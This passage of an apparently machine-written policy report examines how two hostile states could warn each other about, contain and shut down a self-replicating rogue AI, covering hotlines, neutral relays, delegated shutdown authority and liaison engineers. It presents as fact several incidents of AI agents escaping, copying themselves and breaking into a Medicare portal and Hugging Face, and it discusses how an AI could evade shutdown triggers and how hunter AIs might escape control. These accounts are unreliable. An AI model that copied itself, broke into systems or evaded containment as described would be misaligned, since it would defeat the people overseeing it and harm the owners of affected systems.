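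Earlier commitments were vague about time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists companies' promises as of July 2025. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability and posed unmitigated risk. Both commitments concerned a model's capabilities, not whether it had escaped. A 2023 Chinese rule requires "timely" reports to the Cyberspace Administration, but it covers illegal or harmful synthetic content.

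American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks. Chinese companies may tell their government more than they publish, so this is weak evidence about what that government would know.

The procedure that binds the governments of A and B should also require their companies to report a suspected case of self-replication to the duty office within an hour or so. Otherwise a slow company report would delay the warning, however quickly the governments could pass it on. A fast line between Washington and Canberra, for example, would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare break-in any sooner.

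### Do hotlines work?

Nobody can say with much confidence that hotlines have prevented wars. As Ruhl notes, most crisis communications are secret, and historians can't rerun a crisis without the hotline to see how it would have ended. Better relations might also lead two states both to set up a hotline and to settle their disputes.

Some past cases are encouraging. Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War, most of them meant to keep both powers out of the fighting. In October 2020, American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. According to accounts that Ruhl cites, General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, used a military line to assure his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. This "this is not our attack" type of message appears to have helped.

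In other cases a hotline existed but nobody used it. There is no known hotline message from 1983, when Soviet leaders apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and the Indian military reportedly did not use the hotline between the two countries. India acknowledged the accident two days later.

Sometimes one side calls and the other doesn't answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American calls. Richard Armitage, then the deputy secretary of state, said it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". Ruhl reports that China ignored crisis lines again in 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended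 a hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little afterwards. Beijing also cancelled the 2022 maritime safety meetings that Godek and Elmgren take as their model.

Relations have since improved. UA.News reports that a military working group on crisis communication met for the first time on November 2 and 3, 2026. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think new American curbs on AI chips, among other disputes, could test the détente. A dispute over chips could still interrupt the incident channel, even if the talks on the channel exclude chips.

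These failures are strong evidence against any plan that depends on two leaders talking. A government that refuses calls often does so deliberately, to show anger or to avoid committing itself before it has settled on a position. A written warning to a duty office requires much less of the recipient. B's staff can read it, search their own networks and send an acknowledgement that confirms only that the message arrived, while B's leaders go on publicly refusing to speak to A. Such a channel would plausibly survive a political freeze better than a telephone line, and the Russian launch notices are some evidence for this, but nobody has tried it with AI.

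Practice would help too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Operators on the Washington–Moscow line have long exchanged test messages every hour, so each side would soon notice if the other stopped answering. If A and B used a line only in emergencies, their operators might never have seen a warning before the first real one.

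A trusted format could make a deceptive warning more effective, such as one that A sends just before an offensive. B would be safest if the first response on the menu were to search its own machines, because it would lose little by doing so if the warning were false.

### What survives the outbreak of war

A procedure agreed before a war can remain legally in force during it. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on how armed conflict affects treaties. Under these articles, war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, and any provisions the treaty has for wartime apply. A and B could therefore write into their agreement that the procedure continues during hostilities between them and that using it concedes nothing. The clause wouldn't force B to comply, but it would give B's officials a legal basis for answering if they wanted to.

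The practical arrangements are more fragile. Under the 1963 memorandum, each side delivered the tapes for decoding its messages through its embassy in the other's capital, so a hotline built the same way would run short of tapes soon after the embassies closed. Public keys exchanged in peacetime would keep working. The physical line can be cut even without a war, as happened in 1965 when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the Washington–Moscow cable.

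Direct lines can stay open during fighting. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles, drones and aircraft, and the hotline between their military operations chiefs stayed open. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that Pakistan's chief called India's at 3:35 pm on May 10 and that they agreed to stop firing at 5 pm, 85 minutes later. If A sent a warning early and B acted on it within 85 minutes, that would be fast enough for every rate of spread in the growth model. But American officials had been talking to both governments before the call, so the call completed an agreement that others had helped prepare.

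International bodies can also keep receiving notices from both sides of a war. On February 24, 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine informed the IAEA that armed forces had seized the Chernobyl site. Within about a week, Russia had written to the agency to say that it controlled the area around another plant, Zaporizhzhia. Both governments used a procedure that predated the war to notify a body that belonged to neither of them. But neither had to answer the other, and the agency could not stop the fighting around the plants.

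The nearest model for a neutral fallback may be the system for reporting prisoners of war. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, each side sets up an information bureau that forwards prisoners' details, including name, rank, service number and date of birth, by the fastest means available. The details go through the protecting powers and a central agency that the International Committee of the Red Cross runs in Geneva, in neutral Switzerland. Each side has an incentive to send names because it wants news of its own soldiers in return. A and B would have a similar incentive, since each needs the other to find copies on the other's territory.

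A neutral state could hold an AI procedure in much the same way. In peacetime, A and B would give it the message format, the public keys and the contacts for both duty offices. Each would also install a simple terminal linked to the neutral capital. To guard against hidden spying devices, each could receive two identical terminals, take apart one chosen at random and use the other. If A got no acknowledgement on the direct line within 30 minutes, or if war had cut that line, it would send the same signed message through the neutral state.

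This would avoid the slowest part of the Swiss relay of 2020, which was getting messages to and from the right people. A could encrypt everything except the message type and the reply deadline. The neutral state's staff would then know that B owed an answer and could press for one, by telephone or through their ambassador, without reading A's technical secrets. If A wanted the neutral state to search its own computers too, A could send it a readable copy.

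The fallback still needs a link that works when others fail. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American organisation that published the article by Kelly and colleagues, is developing CATALINK, which it describes as a global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. CATALINK is designed to work without the internet, so B could disconnect its networks to slow the AI and still receive messages. Unlike a hotline between two states, a shared network could also include neutral states from the start. No government is known to rely on CATALINK yet, and A and B would have to install it before a crisis.

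With such a link, the specimen warning could reach B's duty office within minutes after A sends it. But an ordinary duty officer can only acknowledge it. To choose any other response from the menu, the officer has to find someone with the authority to switch machines off.

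## What a warned state can do, and who may order it

A's warning has reached B's duty officer, and B's engineers have found one of the files the warning describes on a university server. They could unplug that server in a minute. At the other extreme, B's government could take the whole country off the internet. Wider measures also stop copies that nobody has found yet, but they hurt more people and take longer to undo.

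Whatever B does, the number of copies will fall only if defenders remove the average copy in less time than a copy takes to make a new one. With a doubling time of *d*, that time averages *d* / ln 2, or about 1.44 × *d*. A doubling time of 50 minutes gives defenders 72 minutes per copy, two hours gives them just under three hours, ten hours gives them 14 hours, and two and a half days gives them 3.6 days. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping agents on its own computers, which would have been too slow for the two shortest doubling times.

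### From one server to a whole country

| Measure | Who controls it | How long it takes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate known machines | Owner or hosting company | Minutes, once someone decides | Check the machine and reconnect it |
| Suspend cloud accounts | Cloud company | Unknown; depends on whether the company believes the request | Restore the account |
| Block addresses | Internet providers, network managers | Minutes on one network, unknown for a country | Delete the rule |
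| Halt data centres | Operators, perhaps on government orders | Unknown | Restart, check and reload |
| Cut network links | Internet providers, on government orders | About half an hour for most of Egypt in 2011 | Reconnect; Egypt did so after five days |

An owner can isolate a machine by pulling out the network cable or blocking its connections in software. It is better to leave the power on, because the machine's memory may show where the AI went next. Isolating a machine is quick, and most of the delay comes before it. Services Australia, for example, left its Medicare portal online for five and a half days after OpenAI's email arrived.

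If the AI has stolen a cloud account and started 100 copies on it, the cloud company can stop them all by suspending the account. It also has to cancel any access keys the AI has taken, or the copies may reappear under another name. The company may be in a neutral country, which could help because A and B can each write to it without going through the other.

Blocking addresses is less precise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed commands through public text-sharing sites, so blocking those sites would also have cut off ordinary users. B also has to get the list of addresses to every internet provider before the list goes out of date. But even an incomplete block gives B more time. If it halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, from one in three to one in six, the doubling time in the growth model rises from two hours to three and three-quarters.

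Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. A government could therefore reach much of the hardware through a small number of operators. It would need their cooperation, because data centres have batteries and generators that keep them running when the mains supply is cut. Shutting one down would also stop the computer systems of the hospitals, banks and shops that rent space in it. The AI could still survive at smaller sites, since it needs only a few chips. Barnett also suggests that states might switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors check, though as part of a treaty to restrain AI development. In wartime, B would probably not admit inspectors from A, but it might admit some from a neutral state.

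Cutting links between networks stops copies of the AI from crossing, but copies already inside a network can still spread among the machines that remain connected. Egypt's government ordered internet companies to disconnect in January 2011 to hinder protests. A country that did the same against an AI might cut its own engineers off from the tools and warnings they need. Gruetzemacher writes that shutdowns on this scale work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and a sophisticated AI may have moved to consumer devices.

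### Three last resorts

If defenders miss the containment window, the AI may be running in most countries at once. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways the United States could respond, chosen because one country could in theory carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes an AI that threatens the survival of the American government or of humanity, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

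One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. At its peak, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could be enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and the buildings that house large computing facilities may protect them well. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses might wreck power grids and leave the AI's servers intact. Worst of all, the detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks less destructive measures, such as cutting power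 to a group of data centres, would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets.

Another option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways of doing it.

- The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably foreign.
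- The root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, could go offline. There are 13 of them under 12 operators, nine of which have their headquarters on American territory, so this is the more practical route. But other servers keep copies of the records, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
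- Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the places where undersea cables come ashore. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest would find a way round through satellites and private fibre.

Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

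The last option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete it. The hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI had to search for machines to run on. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative, and a hunter given enough freedom to win might itself escape control. If A's hunter also entered its enemy B's computers uninvited, B would see a second AI breaking in from A.

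Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prevent such a crisis and plan with partners beforehand. He is less pessimistic about the local measures he left out. He expects that earlier planning would allow quick local, regional and national responses, which would do less damage than one country acting alone on a global scale. Such responses have to start while the AI is still on few machines, so B needs someone who can order them immediately.

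### Decisions made in advance

If B's leaders approve every measure themselves, B may have to wait because they are asleep, in hiding or busy with the war. B could avoid that delay by delegating authority in advance.

Gruetzemacher would use automatic "circuit breakers" mainly for accidents, such as AI systems that react to each other too fast for people to intervene. For an AI that resists control, he prefers that people authorise measures step by step, with more severe measures needing more senior approval. This is reasonable because an intelligent opponent could learn what triggers a circuit breaker and avoid it. But each extra approval takes time, and the people who must give it may be hard to reach in a war.

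Governments have accepted this kind of delegation even for nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower first allowed it in the mid-1950s for the air defence of American territory, according to Burr (2001) of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Eisenhower then extended it to other kinds of attack and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) explains that he wanted top commanders to be able to respond rapidly.

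The permission had strict conditions. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the order to the head of the American bomber force, describes a situation in which he had authenticated a nuclear attack through procedures the president had approved and could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar order, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to warn his aircrews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A draft from February 1957, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately.

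No commander used this authority in war, which is some evidence that strict conditions can prevent misuse, but doesn't show that the system would have worked in an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently continued the instructions, and that it is unclear how many commanders held the authority. The instructions stayed secret for about four decades. B should be more open, because a sudden shutdown in B will alarm A less if A already knows that B's officials have standing permission to order one.

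Stock exchanges went further and made the decision automatic. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. Gruetzemacher cites the New York Stock Exchange's version, Rule 80B, as a model for AI. Under the current limits, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. Trading stopped at the 7% limit four times in March 2020 and resumed as planned each time. Prices often kept falling afterward, but the halts are meant only to give people time to think.

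Trading halts worked less well in two earlier cases. In 1997 the New York limits were still set in points on the Dow Jones index, and share prices had risen so much since regulators chose those limits that a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading on October 27. After the half-hour break, prices dropped so fast that the exchange closed early. A limit such as "100 copies" could also become outdated as AI systems spread faster. China introduced trading halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week. Investors seem to have rushed to sell as prices approached the limit because they feared being locked in, and on January 7 the market closed for the day in under half an hour. If the trigger for a shutdown were known, an AI could likewise copy itself as fast as possible just before reaching it, or stay below it. A and B could publish who may order a shutdown and for how long, while keeping the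 technical trigger to themselves.

### The man who stopped WannaCry

The third precedent involved no delegation. On Friday, May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm was locking computers around the world for ransom. A 22-year-old British researcher who called himself MalwareTech was supposed to be on holiday that week, according to his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm and found reports of infections across Britain's National Health Service, according to the account quoted in Pixel Envy's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Ransomware Attack*.

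He got a sample of the worm from another researcher, ran it in a test environment and saw it try to contact an unregistered web domain. Silicon UK's *WannaCry can be stopped but its impact has been felt worldwide* reports that he registered the domain at around 4:30 pm. Registering such domains was part of his job, because the connections they receive show how malware is spreading. According to BGR, which quotes the Guardian, the domain cost $10.69 and immediately received thousands of connections a second.

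Registering the domain stopped the worm, which he hadn't expected. Each copy looked up the domain before spreading and shut down if it got an answer. About two hours after he came home from lunch, he had slowed an attack in dozens of countries without needing a government's approval or a diplomat to carry a message.

He was lucky. A rogue AI is unlikely to come with an off switch that anyone can buy, and registering a domain found in an unknown program might as well set off something worse. His success was also incomplete. By May 15, Check Point Research had found a variant with a different domain and registered that one too (*WannaCry*, 2017), and DomainTools' *WannaCry* (2017) describes a version with no off switch. Meanwhile, he and a colleague had to defend the original domain against attackers trying to knock it offline, which would have let the worm start spreading again.

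DomainTools also points out that companies should have wanted their computers to reach the domain. A company that blocked it as suspicious would have kept the worm running on its own network. An official who can block addresses nationwide could make the same mistake on a much larger scale, so B's engineers should test a block on a few machines first if they have time.

B can still learn from this case that private researchers and companies can take some useful steps faster than any government, if the law lets them. B could give them legal protection in advance for steps that affect only their own systems or that anyone may take, such as registering an unused domain.

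### When to act without proof

Most of the time, B's official will have to decide whether to shut something down before anyone has confirmed the alarm. A simple rule helps. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is true, *H* the extra harm from waiting if it is true, and *C* the cost of a needless shutdown if it is false. If the alarm is true, B has to shut the machines down sooner or later, so the cost of doing so cancels out. The expected losses are then

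act at once: (1 − *q*) × *C*

wait for confirmation: *q* × *H*

Acting at once is better if

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a needless shutdown does 1 unit of harm (*C*) and waiting when the alarm is true does 9 (*H*). The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so B should act even if the alarm is probably false, as long as the chance that it is true is above 10%. If *C* is 9 and *H* is 1, the threshold is 90%, and B should wait until it is nearly certain. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that the alarm is true, the average harm in the first case is 0.7 from acting at once and 2.7 from waiting. In the second case, it is 6.3 from acting and 0.3 from waiting.

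Disconnecting a few servers for an hour does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake. A signed warning and a matching file would probably be enough to pass a 10% threshold within minutes. Halting a large data centre, or cutting a country's links in the middle of a war, can do irreversible harm, and reaching the 90% confidence needed takes longer and requires people with wider responsibilities. B's leaders should therefore delegate the reversible measures and reserve decisions on the irreversible ones for themselves.

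The threshold also depends on how fast the AI spreads. Suppose B knows of 100 copies, and confirmation would take 12 hours. The table measures harm in units of the damage one copy does, and compares a needless shutdown that does 100 units of harm with one that does 1,000.

| Doubling time | Extra copies after 12 hours | Threshold if *C* is 100 | Threshold if *C* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6,300 | 1.6% | 14% |
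| 10 hours | 130 | 44% | 89% |
| 2.5 days | 15 | 87% | 99% |

If the copies double every two hours, even the expensive measure is worth taking on weak evidence. But if they double every two and a half days, B gains little by acting before its leaders have met. Delegation therefore matters most when the AI spreads fast, and B could delegate more authority if its engineers measure a short doubling time.

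All these numbers are guesses, and *C* is easy to underestimate because it includes the loss of trust after a false alarm. The rule also assumes that waiting will resolve B's uncertainty. If B would be just as unsure after 12 hours, the case for acting at once is stronger.

An official who follows the rule correctly will often order shutdowns that prove needless. With a threshold of 10%, up to nine out of ten shutdowns could be needless and the policy would still be worth having. Few officials would keep their jobs after nine public mistakes, and after two they might start asking their ministers first. B would have to protect officials from blame and compensate the owners of the machines, or the officials would not use the authority delegated to them.

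### What the permission could say

B could give the authority to the head of its national cybersecurity centre and to a deputy on every shift, so that someone who holds it is always on duty. The authority would cover isolating machines, suspending cloud accounts and blocking addresses, with a limit on how many machines an official may disconnect at once. Ministers would keep the power to halt data centres and cut network links. The authority would exclude some systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

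The permission could require as evidence both a signed warning from A and a match that B's own engineers have found in B. Without a warning, logs showing a complete model copying itself between machines with different owners could be enough. The official would report to a minister within 15 minutes of acting, much as Eisenhower's commanders had to report immediately.

Each order could expire after 24 hours unless a minister renewed it, and a minister could cancel it sooner. Operators would need a way to check that a cancellation was genuine, since the AI might forge one. They also shouldn't reconnect an infected machine just because an order has expired. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until checks confirm that the threat is gone, which would let owners recover some of their work.

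Another of his proposals is riskier. He wants circuit breakers to disconnect if they are themselves compromised. That makes sense for a single server, but if B applied it to a national network, an attacker could black out the country by damaging the breaker. He also suggests that the most severe shutdowns may be necessary if nobody can reach the people in charge, which resembles Eisenhower's condition that communications had failed. In a war, though, B's leaders may be out of reach because A has bombed their communications, so losing contact with them would not show that an AI is spreading. B would be safer if officials who could not reach them were allowed to use only the reversible measures.

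### False alarms, forged alarms and enemy advantage

An honest mistake can do a lot of damage if software applies it everywhere at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some companies needed days to recover. The effects of a mistaken order to disconnect machines could also last long after the order was cancelled. Limiting how many machines an order can cover would help, and so would disconnecting them in small groups and checking each group before continuing.

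It is harder to fool B with a forged alarm if B requires a match on its own computers before it acts. A could still plant files on B's servers and then send a warning about them. If the files were harmless lookalikes, B's logs would not show them copying themselves. If A released a real self-replicating AI, B would have to isolate it no matter who had sent it. Requiring a match doesn't protect B against a warning that is true but exaggerated, which might persuade it to disconnect far more than it needed to. This is another reason to let B's engineers decide how much to shut down.

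A might also take B's shutdown for an attack or for preparations for one. Vermeer's nuclear pulse is the extreme example, but even if much of B's network just suddenly went offline, A's generals might think B was hiding troop movements. B can reduce this risk by telling A in advance, through the intermediary if necessary, which measures it is taking and when they will end. Isolating single machines would barely be visible from outside and shouldn't alarm anyone. Players in the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues thought it sensible to isolate data centres whoever was behind the attack.

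The objection that an enemy could exploit the outage is stronger, and nobody seems to have a good answer to it. If B disconnects computers that its army uses for supplies or air defence, A can attack while they are down, even if its warning was sincere. B can leave such systems out of the permission and let military commanders decide about them, but then the AI may survive in the systems where searching for it would be most dangerous for B. A and B could agree to switch off comparable systems at the same time, but neither could easily check that the other had done so, and "comparable" would be hard to define during a war.

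Finally, leaders may fear losing control of the war to technicians. If each order expires, is reported to leaders within minutes and can be cancelled by them, they would lose at most a day of control over a limited number of computers. The greater danger is that ministers will keep renewing an order without reviewing it. B could require new evidence that copies are still active for each renewal.

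### What Trump and Xi agreed

An understanding between the United States and China bears on whether a computer may make such decisions at all. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", The Straits Times reports. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

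The two governments describe the conversation differently (Rediff, 2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing China's Xinhua news agency, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This aim is broader and doesn't include the specific promise about military decisions that Bessent described. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, the White House put it in writing and an official Chinese summary echoed it (Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*).

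As Bessent worded it, the understanding would not affect most automatic containment. A civilian agency that disconnects a university server is not conducting a military operation, even if a program does it without human approval. The understanding also would not affect authority delegated in advance to a named person, because a human makes the decision.

How the understanding applies to military networks is less clear. If an AI tool disconnected an army's supply computers, that could be one of the "military decisions" in Bessent's first phrase, but perhaps not a "major" action. A hunter/killer AI that A's armed forces sent into B's data centres would be much more likely to count as a major action, which a human would have to approve. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how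 much human involvement is enough. If they ever write the understanding down, they could state that a country may automatically isolate its own computers.

Requiring a human to approve each step adds little delay if that person can judge the evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. A duty officer who has never seen a log of an AI copying itself could do the same when asked to approve a shutdown in the middle of the night.

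## Permanent technical liaisons

A government could avoid such blind approvals if engineers who can read the log were on duty at the intermediary around the clock. They would test their equipment every day and use file formats that A and B have agreed on. The neutral state could employ them, or A and B could each send their own. Ambassadors would still carry threats and peace offers, and the engineers would handle only technical messages.

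Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. Keeping two engineers and a translator on every shift would therefore take about 15 people. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the planned US-China incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff too. He suggested that they could work through existing AI safety institutions.

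### One shift, one warning

A sent the sample warning at 06:40 on March 14, when the copies were doubling about every 2.3 hours. The timeline below assumes that the warning goes through a neutral capital, where one of the neutral state's own engineers is on shift. The times are invented, but a practised team could plausibly keep to them.

| Time | What the engineer does | Copies, if nobody removes any |
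|---|---|---|
| 06:40 | Receives the warning and the evidence, and checks A's signature | 47 |
| 06:50 | Starts checking the evidence on an isolated computer | 49 |
| 07:20 | Puts a question to A's engineers | 57 |
| 07:40 | Sends search instructions to B's network operators | 63 |
| 08:30 | Passes a question from B to A | 81 |

The evidence arrives as plain text in a fixed layout. A small program rejects anything else, which makes it hard to hide malicious software in the message.

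The engineer then checks that the clocks in the logs agree and that the model arrives on each machine before the copy there starts. A diplomat could easily miss that a rogue AI may run on weights anyone can download, as the copies in the Palisade study did. The fingerprint of those weights would match every lawful copy in B, and operators might isolate dozens of innocent universities and companies. An engineer could spot this problem by comparing the fingerprint with a list of published models. At 07:20 he asks A for something more specific, such as the fingerprint of the program that does the copying.

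B's operators need instructions they can follow without studying the evidence. The engineer might ask data centres to list every machine that has received more than 50 gigabytes from an unfamiliar address since the previous evening and started heavy GPU work soon afterwards. The engineer would ask cloud companies to list accounts that suddenly rented many GPU machines. In both requests, the engineer would explain what to do with a match and whom to tell.

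At 08:30, B's engineers report a file that behaves as A described but has a different fingerprint. They want to know whether A has seen this variant. If A's engineers are at their desks, the answer could take 15 minutes. At the pace of the Swiss relay in January 2020, a question and its answer might take ten hours, so three questions would take 30 hours, enough time for 13 doublings.

The engineer logs every message, with the time and the name of the person who released it. The next shift can then continue without repeating questions to A, and A and B have a shared record if they later disagree about what they arranged. The log should stay off any network, because the AI might read it there.

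All this shortens the relay and the technical part of verification. In the invented example of six twelve-hour stages, the relay might take one hour instead of twelve. If checking takes eight of the twelve hours for "verify and decide", and an engineer cuts that to two, the total falls from 72 hours to 55. Attribution might also be faster, because the engineers can compare evidence from both countries, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on July 20. But B's leaders still need four hours to decide, and A's leaders still have to agree to send a warning.

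### Where the engineers sit

| Design | Speed | Cost | Spying | In wartime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both enemies in one room | Answers in minutes | Two national teams and a host | Each side can watch the other's experts work | Either government can recall its team |
| Separate rooms, with neutral staff between them | Perhaps ten minutes more per exchange | Highest, with three teams | Enemies see only what the other side sends, but neutral staff see more | Neutral staff can carry on alone |
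| Remote experts on call | Perhaps an hour before the first answer at night | Lowest | Others may tap the lines | Experts may be out of reach |

There is a good argument for having liaisons on site. Robert Hamilton, an American colonel who handled military calls with the Russians in Syria, explains in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022) why his commander wanted an interpreter in the room instead of on the phone. The two could read each other's expressions and mute the phone to discuss what the Russians meant. Engineers from A and B would want the same privacy, so each side would need its own room next to any shared one.

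In July 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine, the UN and Turkey opened a centre in Istanbul to let ships carry grain from Ukrainian ports. Both enemies sent delegations, and their inspectors boarded ships together with Turkish and UN colleagues. Russia suspended its participation for four days that autumn after an attack on its fleet, then ended the arrangement in July 2023. Enemies can evidently work side by side through a year of heavy fighting, but only as long as both governments want to. A ship's cargo is also much less sensitive than the logs of a government's networks.

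Separate rooms seem best for A and B, mainly because the neutral engineers could keep working if one team left. Specialists at home could still help with unusual questions. Relying on them alone would save money, but someone would have to find them first, and a delay of that kind once led to deaths in Syria.

### The line over Syria

Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, while an American-led coalition was already attacking the Islamic State there. The two militaries soon agreed on a 24-hour telephone line for "deconfliction", their term for keeping their forces apart. *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019) describes how the line linked mid-level officers at an American command centre in Qatar with a Russian air base in Syria. An American general told The Washington Times (2017) that his staff spoke with the Russians by phone 15 to 20 times a day.

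On September 17, 2016, coalition aircraft bombed soldiers they took for Islamic State fighters. The soldiers were probably aligned with the Syrian government. According to the investigation summarised by KRCU Public Radio (2016), the strikes began at 13:55 and the Russians called to raise the alarm at 14:25. Air Force Times' *Investigation confirmation bias mistakes led coalition to mistakenly bomb Syrian troops* (2016) reports that a colonel answered the phone, but the Russians declined to give him the message. They wanted to speak to their usual contact, who was on the other side of the base. They waited 27 minutes, during which 15 of the 37 strikes took place. The bombing ended four minutes after they passed on the message.

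The line worked, and the person on duty could probably have stopped the strikes, but the callers didn't trust someone they didn't know. CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) recommended getting critical information more quickly to whoever is available. A and B would need the same rule. If the number of copies of an AI doubles every 50 minutes, it grows by 45% in 27 minutes.

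The coalition had also made a mistake. When it told the Russians about the planned strike, it gave them the wrong coordinates, which may be why they didn't object in time. A standard form can prevent that kind of error only if somebody checks the entries.

The hardest call may also come at night. In 2017 a Russian general telephoned without warning to demand that American troops leave their base at al-Tanf within 48 hours or face attack. A young airman on the night shift had to interpret. The American commander then set up a second cell for ground operations, with Hamilton and four interpreters. Hamilton spoke Russian well enough to translate letters but left the technical conversations between commanders to the interpreters. A liaison post would need people who can interpret such conversations on every shift.

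The line did not prevent a battle near Khasham in eastern Syria on February 7, 2018. Several hundred fighters, including mercenaries from the Russian company Wagner, attacked a post where American advisers were working with local allies. In CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018), the American air commander said that the coalition had watched the force gather for a week and had reminded the Russians that coalition personnel were there. The coalition called the Russians again as soon as the attack began, then approved strikes that lasted more than three hours.

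Harrigian described the conversations as professional throughout. But Weiss and Ng write that the Russian officers denied any connection with the attackers, and RFE/RL quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman as saying that the Russians had given assurances that no Russians were involved. The Pentagon estimated that about 100 attackers died. Weiss and Ng write that hundreds of Russian contractors were killed or wounded.

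It is still unclear whether the officers on the line were lying or had no control over Wagner, but either way the calls failed to stop the attack. They may have helped keep regular Russian forces out of the fight, though nobody outside Moscow can confirm this. If the AI were running in a secret military laboratory, B's liaison might likewise tell A that B had found nothing, either because he believed it or because he had orders to deny what he knew.

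Some promises made over the line didn't last either. In June 2016 American officers used it to get Russia to stop an air attack on al-Tanf, but Russian planes struck again 90 minutes later. Weiss and Ng write that Russian forces also sometimes created dangerous situations to force a conversation. Similarly, B could send A false alarms about an AI and use A's replies to find out what A knows.

Moscow announced several times that it was suspending the arrangement, but Weiss and Ng found that nobody had ever shut the line down.

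### Watch desks and police contacts

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow are the closest existing arrangement to a permanent liaison. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the American centre translates incoming messages immediately and sends them to the agencies that need them. A person at each end tests the line every two hours. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists six working languages. The governments have approved the message formats in advance, so staff don't have to ask a superior each time.

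The staff can also send unplanned messages. On September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's direct link to the Russian military was down when American forces went on high alert. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia.

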